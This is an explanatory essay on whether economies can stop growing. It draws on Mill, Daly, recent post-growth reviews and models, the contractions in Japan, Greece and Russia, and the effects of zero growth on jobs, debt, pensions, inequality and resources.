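Growth might end because of physical limits, a shrinking population or a deliberate choice, and what happens next depends partly on how it ends. An economy that expands by half a percent a year is still growing, though slowly, while a stationary economy produces about the same amount every year. Degrowth is a planned reduction in the energy and materials an economy uses, which would probably lower GDP as well. An unplanned contraction, such as a depression, could lower GDP by the same amount, but a government that planned degrowth could decide in advance how to share the remaining work and income.

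### From Mill's stationary state to degrowth

Many early economists dreaded the end of growth. Adam Smith thought workers prosper only while an economy is growing. John Stuart Mill disagreed in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) and hoped people would choose a stationary state "long before necessity compels them to it". In that state, population and capital would stop growing, but knowledge and culture could keep improving, and inventions would shorten the working day instead of raising output. Mill thought only poor countries still needed much more production, while rich ones mainly needed better distribution.

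Herman Daly developed this idea into the steady-state economy in the 1970s. A society would hold its population and stock of physical goods constant, and maintain them with as little throughput as possible. For example, a town with 10,000 houses that last 50 years has to build 200 new ones a year. If the houses lasted 100 years, it would need only 100 new ones a year. The townspeople would be just as well housed, but the construction industry would use half the materials and add less to GDP. To limit throughput, Daly also proposed that people harvest renewable resources no faster than they regrow, release waste no faster than nature absorbs it, and use up non-renewable resources no faster than they develop renewable substitutes.

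*Post-growth*, a 2025 review by Kallis, Hickel and colleagues in The Lancet Planetary Health, uses "post-growth" for all proposals to meet human needs without pursuing GDP growth. These include degrowth, which is the most openly anti-capitalist, and Daly's steady state. Most of their proponents expect or accept a lower GDP in rich countries but do not aim for it. The policies they discuss most include shorter working hours, a guaranteed job or income, free basic services, and taxes on wealth and carbon.

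### Japan, Greece and Russia

No country has tried degrowth. Among large rich countries, Japan has come closest to a stationary economy. Greece and Russia went through deep, unplanned contractions.

| Measure | Japan, 1990–2024 | Greece, 2007–2013 | Russia, 1990–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in real GDP | about +30% | about −26% | about −43% |
| Average change per year | +0.8% | −5% | −7% |
| Highest unemployment | 5.4% | about 27.5% | about 13% |
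| Life expectancy | 79 to 84 years | 80 to 81 years | 69 to 67 years, with a low of 64 in 1994 |
| Output back at its earlier level | Never far below it | Not by 2024 | 2007 |

Japan's growth slowed sharply after a bubble in share and property prices burst around 1990. Much of the later weakness in total GDP came from a shrinking working-age population. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Gustavo Ventura and Wen Yao calculated that GDP per working-age adult rose by 31.9% between 1998 and 2019, slightly more than the 29.5% in the United States. The population aged 15 to 64 fell by about 12 million between 1990 and 2024, but the number of people with jobs rose because more women and older people went out to work. Average working hours fell by about a fifth.

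Japan's slowdown still caused problems. Suicides rose by about a third in 1998, after a banking crisis, and many younger workers could find only temporary or part-time jobs. Gross government debt rose from about 65% of GDP in 1990 to about 235% in 2024. Japan could carry this debt because interest rates stayed near zero for most of the period and its central bank bought about half of the government's bonds.

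Greece had borrowed heavily before 2008. When lenders stopped trusting its government, it had to cut spending and raise taxes during a recession, and it couldn't devalue its currency because it used the euro. Suicides rose by around 40% between 2008 and 2013, but life expectancy rose slightly. Lasting growth returned only in 2017, with the help of large loans from other European governments, a write-down of its debt to private lenders, lower wages and a boom in tourism. In 2024 output was still about 15% below its peak.

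Russia's contraction was much deadlier. Men's life expectancy fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994. By one estimate, 2.5 to 3 million more middle-aged adults died between 1992 and 2001 than would have at 1991 death rates. Alcohol was a major cause, along with stress and failing health services. Some of the deaths may have been delayed from the late 1980s, when an anti-alcohol campaign temporarily reduced drinking. Output recovered after a 1998 devaluation made Russian goods cheaper and oil prices began a long rise.

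The falls in Greece and Russia were large, fast and lasting enough to count as economic collapses, but they affected death rates very differently. In the Czech Republic, output fell by roughly a tenth after communism ended and life expectancy rose. The size of a contraction therefore doesn't determine how many people die, and institutions that keep working can prevent many of the deaths.

Contractions also do more harm than the weak benefits of growth in rich countries might suggest. Kallis and colleagues report that happiness tends to fall when GDP falls but does not reliably rise when GDP rises, so evidence that extra income adds little to happiness does not show that losing income would be painless.

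### If the whole world stopped growing

All three countries could trade with growing economies. Japan's exports rose from about 10% of its GDP to more than 20%, and its people earn large incomes from factories and shares abroad. Greece had foreign tourists and lenders, and hundreds of thousands of its workers emigrated. Russia sold oil while world oil use rose every year, largely because of growth in China.

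A world that stopped growing could not recover in any of these ways, because one country's exports are another's imports and there would be nowhere else to emigrate to. It also couldn't borrow technology from a more innovative neighbor, as Japan did. Japan is good evidence that a rich country can go more than three decades with very little growth in total output and keep most people in work. But its experience doesn't show that a world without growth would be stable, and Japan never stopped growing entirely.

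In other ways, stopping growth is harder for a single country than for the whole world. Kallis and colleagues warn that the first country to give up growth could lose capital and geopolitical power to its rivals. Long before 1820, world output grew by only about 0.2% a year without collapsing, but economies then had no public pensions and few large debts. Modern economies might therefore depend on growth in ways that older ones did not.

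### Unemployment when productivity rises

Total hours of work equal output divided by output per hour. If output stays constant while output per hour rises by 1.5% a year, total hours have to fall by about 1.5% a year. If each worker's hours stayed the same, employers would need 31% fewer workers after 25 years. Keeping everyone in work would require shortening a working year of 1,700 hours to about 1,170 hours after 25 years and about 810 after 50.

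The Canadian economist Peter Victor tested whether Canada's economy could stop growing without collapsing, using LowGrow, a model he published with Gideon Rosenbluth in 2007. In one run, growth slowed gradually and stopped around 2030. With a working year about 15% shorter and more help for poor people, unemployment fell to about 4% and poverty halved. When growth stopped without such policies, unemployment, poverty and government debt rose out of control.

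Victor and the British economist Tim Jackson later added banks and debt to the model. Kallis and colleagues compare the new version with Eurogreen, a model of France. They report that in both models, shorter working hours and a shift toward labor-intensive work such as health care keep people employed without growth. Public debt rises, though not to levels they consider unsustainable.

Shorter hours need not raise employers' costs. If hours fall only as fast as productivity rises, each worker produces as much per year as before, so an employer can keep paying the same yearly wage. For decades, workers would have to accept more free time instead of higher pay. Some would want the money, and skilled staff would be hard to replace where they are scarce. Basil Oberholzer concluded from his own model that shorter hours threaten economic stability. LowGrow and Eurogreen therefore show that full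 employment without growth is possible under particular policies, but they don't show that an economy would reach it by itself.

### Interest on debt

Banks create most money by making loans. A borrower who receives $100 at 5% interest has to pay back more than the bank created, so some economists argue that the economy must keep growing to supply the difference. In 2009 Mathias Binswanger built a model in which the economy could not sustain zero growth in the long run.

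Jackson and Victor (2015), in *Credit creation and the ‘growth imperative’*, concluded the opposite, that neither bank lending nor interest by itself makes growth necessary. Their model tracks every payment from one part of the economy to another, so no money can vanish.

For example, suppose firms owe banks $100 billion and pay $5 billion of interest a year. The banks pass this on to their staff, depositors and shareholders, who spend it on the firms' products. The firms get the $5 billion back as sales and can pay the interest again next year, with no growth in output or debt.

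The balance breaks down if the recipients save their interest and lend it out. At 5% compound interest, the $100 billion debt would grow to about $1.15 trillion in 50 years while the borrowers' income stayed the same. A stationary economy can therefore have positive interest rates only if lenders, as a group, spend what they earn. Kallis and colleagues cite a study of ten historical economies with little or no growth, in which interest-bearing debt often caused trouble. Some of these societies cancelled debts or banned compound interest.

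*The Structure Agency Relation of Growth Imperative Hypotheses in a Credit Economy* describes a related problem caused by saving. People's decisions about saving and investing keep the interest rate above the level at which everyone could find work. Without growth, this causes lasting unemployment, unlike in Mill's stationary state. Governments would then face political pressure to restore growth, even if the banking system could do without it.

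Most of these models treat all firms as one, so they can't show which firms would fail. Terry-Doyle and Barrett (2025), in *Implications of zero-growth economics analysed with an agent-based model*, simulated many separate households, firms and banks. They set average productivity growth at either 2% a year or zero and kept everything else the same. Firms borrow more when profits are good, and banks cut lending after losses, so the model produces its own booms and crises.

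The economy kept working without growth. GDP fluctuated less, unemployment was lower, and workers received a larger share of income. But inflation was higher, a few firms gained more of the market, and economic crises were more frequent and more severe. More firms went bankrupt during those crises.

The lower unemployment is weaker evidence than it looks, because Terry-Doyle and Barrett stopped growth by stopping productivity growth, so firms never needed fewer workers to produce the same output. Their model also has no government, so it leaves out unemployment benefits and public spending, two of the usual ways to soften a crisis. The model supports the view that debt and interest don't make zero growth impossible, but it also suggests that a stationary economy would need strong protection against financial crises.

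### Public debt and pensions

Slow growth makes government debt harder to carry. The yearly change in the ratio of debt to GDP is approximately

(i − g)d − s

where d is the present ratio, i is the interest rate, g is the growth rate, and s is the government's budget surplus before interest, as a share of GDP. Both rates are corrected for inflation. Suppose debt equals 100% of GDP and the interest rate is 2%. With growth of 2%, the ratio stays constant if the budget balances before interest. With no growth, the government needs a surplus of 2% of GDP every year to hold it there. Japan, with debt of 235%, would need 4.7%.

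In *Public debt and the post-growth challenge*, Jackson and Jackson (2025) describe a choice between cutting budgets and letting the debt ratio spiral upward. Aging populations and climate costs add to the pressure. They conclude that stabilizing debt will be difficult at any growth rate, but that more flexible fiscal and monetary policy would help. Some post-growth authors want governments to pay for services with newly created money and to prevent inflation with taxes. Kallis and colleagues note the risk that politicians would create the money but not raise the taxes. Interest rates might fall when growth stops, as they did in Japan, which would make the debt problem much smaller.

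Pensions are difficult to fund without growth because many countries pay them out of current workers' wages. If a pension is half the average wage and there are four workers per pensioner, each worker contributes 12.5% of wages. With two workers per pensioner, each contributes 25%. If the number of workers per pensioner falls from four to two over 40 years while wages rise by 1.5% a year, workers still take home 56% more than at the start. If wages don't grow, they take home 14% less.

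A society without growth can still pay pensions, but it has to decide whether people will contribute more, receive smaller pensions or retire later. Kallis and colleagues acknowledge that researchers cannot calibrate models of such changes with historical data, because no welfare state has gone through them. They also cite research that attributes British social care's dependence on growth partly to aging and partly to private owners who need quick profits.

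### Conflict over shares

A growing economy can give poor people more without taking anything from others. Suppose the poorest fifth of households receive 5% of national income. With 2% annual growth, their income could double in about two and a half years if everyone else went without a raise. With no growth, doubling it would require cutting everyone else's income by about 5%. That cut is modest, but people usually resist a loss more strongly than a missed gain.

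The economist Thomas Piketty argued that slow growth also makes inequality worse. When wealth earns 5% a year and the economy grows by 1%, people who reinvest most of their returns get richer faster than everyone else. Jackson and Victor tested this argument in a 2016 paper and found that inequality did not have to rise. The result depended on how easily firms can replace workers with machines (the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor). If they can do it easily, owners take a growing share of income as growth slows. If they can't, wages hold up better, and taxes on capital can prevent most of the remaining rise in inequality.

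Both views have some historical support. Inequality rose in many countries after 1980 even though their economies were growing, so growth is not enough to keep inequality down. Inequality fell during the first half of the twentieth century partly because wars destroyed wealth. But governments have long used growth to avoid arguments about distribution, and nobody knows how well democracies would handle those arguments if they became permanent.

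### Living well on less energy

A smaller economy would be easier to accept if people could meet their needs with much less energy. In 2020 Joel Millward-Hopkins and colleagues estimated that giving everyone a modest home, enough food, health care, schooling, transport and internet access would take about 15 gigajoules, or 4,200 kilowatt-hours, per person a year. At that rate, 10 billion people in 2050 would use about 60% less energy than the world uses today. Kallis and colleagues cite this as evidence that everyone could live decently within the 1.5°C carbon budget. They also cite a review in which better technology and lower demand together reduce energy use by 40% to 60% and material use by 56%.

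These are estimates of what is physically possible. They assume that everyone has very efficient buildings, vehicles and appliances, and that nobody consumes much more than anyone else. Kallis and colleagues note that such a world would have very little room for excess or inequality. In a comparison of 92 countries, none met all the social goals while staying within its share of the planet's limits, though Costa Rica came close.

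### A stationary economy can still run out

Stopping growth doesn't make an economy sustainable, because even a low, constant rate of use eventually exhausts a finite stock of resources. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen made this objection to Daly's steady-state economy in the 1970s.

In *Economics for a Safe Operating Space*, a discussion paper from the IZA Institute of Labor Economics, Gries and Naudé (2025) examine the problem with the Cobb–Douglas function that Solow used. The first version of their model includes recycling but otherwise gives much the same results as Solow's and Stiglitz's models. Consumption can stay constant, or grow if technology improves, while the use of a finite material falls.

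Gries and Naudé call the assumption behind these results a "sleight of hand" because it lets people divide the remaining material into ever smaller amounts without limit. They add a minimum amount, R_min, that production needs every year. Once material use has fallen to R_min, more capital can't reduce it, and the finite stock will eventually run out. The economy can survive only if it gets at least R_min from renewable sources, such as sunlight, and it has to use part of its output each year to collect these resources.

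A post-growth economy would therefore still need to switch completely to renewable energy and materials. This follows almost directly from the minimum, so it is more a point of logic than a finding about the real world, but it matters because it applies to both green growth and degrowth. Gries and Naudé think renewable energy could replace fossil fuels, though with great difficulty. They are less sure that every finite material has a substitute, and they warn against concluding from their model that a sustainable economy is possible at all.

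Lower consumption would make the switch easier, since people would need fewer solar panels and mines. But it might also reduce the money and research available to build them. Their model doesn't show which effect is larger.

### How strong is degrowth research?

*Reviewing studies of degrowth* (Savin and van den Bergh, 2024) examined 561 publications with "degrowth" or "post-growth" in the title. Only 17 used a formal model, 31 analyzed quantitative data and 23 analyzed qualitative data such as interviews. The review classed the rest, almost 90%, as opinion rather than analysis. Many of the case studies covered small or unusual places, such as a Missouri ecovillage of about 30 people or a pair of remote Greek islands. Few publications looked at the effects on a whole economy or at which policies would work.

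In *A response to Savin and van den Bergh* (2024), the French economist Timothée Parrique objects that the selection missed much of the best work. He points out that the paper behind the Eurogreen model uses the word "degrowth" 32 times but was not in the sample, because the word is not in its title. He also quotes the researcher Julia Steinberger, who led a degrowth project that published 33 papers. About half of them were data analysis or modeling, but only two of the 33 would have qualified. Parrique also argues that theoretical work without equations is not mere opinion, because if it were, much of political economy would be opinion too.

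Both objections are fair, and the 90% figure is a poor guide to the quality of the field's best research. *A broader landscape of post-growth pathways* (Pérez-Sánchez and Slameršak, 2026) identified 60 modeling studies of whole economies by also including work that fits post-growth ideas without using the name. Most appeared in the past five years. But the larger sample doesn't resolve the criticism that case studies of ecovillages reveal little about national economies. Kallis and colleagues are leading supporters of post-growth who chose the studies they considered most important, so their review can't show how typical those studies are.

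Savin and van den Bergh also question what the models demonstrate. Many of the models assume that output falls but don't specify a policy that would reduce it. In Eurogreen's degrowth scenario, inequality falls but the government runs a larger deficit, which voters might not accept. Victor estimated in 2012 that if Canada relied on shrinking its economy as well as on cleaner technology to make deep cuts in emissions, its GDP would have to fall by about half. That fall would be larger than Russia's in the 1990s, though planned and spread over a longer time.

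### Poverty and political support

Countries that meet basic social goals, such as good health and the end of extreme poverty, typically do so at a GDP of around $15,000 per person in 2011 prices, according to Kallis and colleagues. In 2022, world GDP per person was only a little higher than that. If growth stopped now, people would have to share world output almost equally for everyone to reach that level. The economist Branko Milanovic calculated in 2017 that about 86% of people in rich countries have incomes above the world average, so they would have to accept less.

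For this reason, nearly all post-growth authors want poor countries to keep growing. Poor countries could still suffer if rich ones bought less from them, because many depend on exports for jobs and for money to repay foreign debts. Kallis and colleagues reply that rich countries obtain labor and materials from poorer ones too cheaply, so reducing this trade might free resources for the poorer countries' own needs. They accept that the change could do damage without new policies to manage it.

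Public support for post-growth ideas depends on how surveys ask about them. Kallis and colleagues cite a survey in which most Europeans favored such ideas. Savin and van den Bergh found that when researchers ask more specific questions, people prefer green growth or ignoring GDP as a target over degrowth. In a survey of 1,250 Canadians, "sustainable degrowth" was the least popular of the terms tested. The term itself explains part of the opposition, but Savin and van den Bergh also argue that governments have failed to cut emissions fast enough largely because voters resist strict climate policies, and that a plan to reduce voters' incomes as well would probably be harder to pass.
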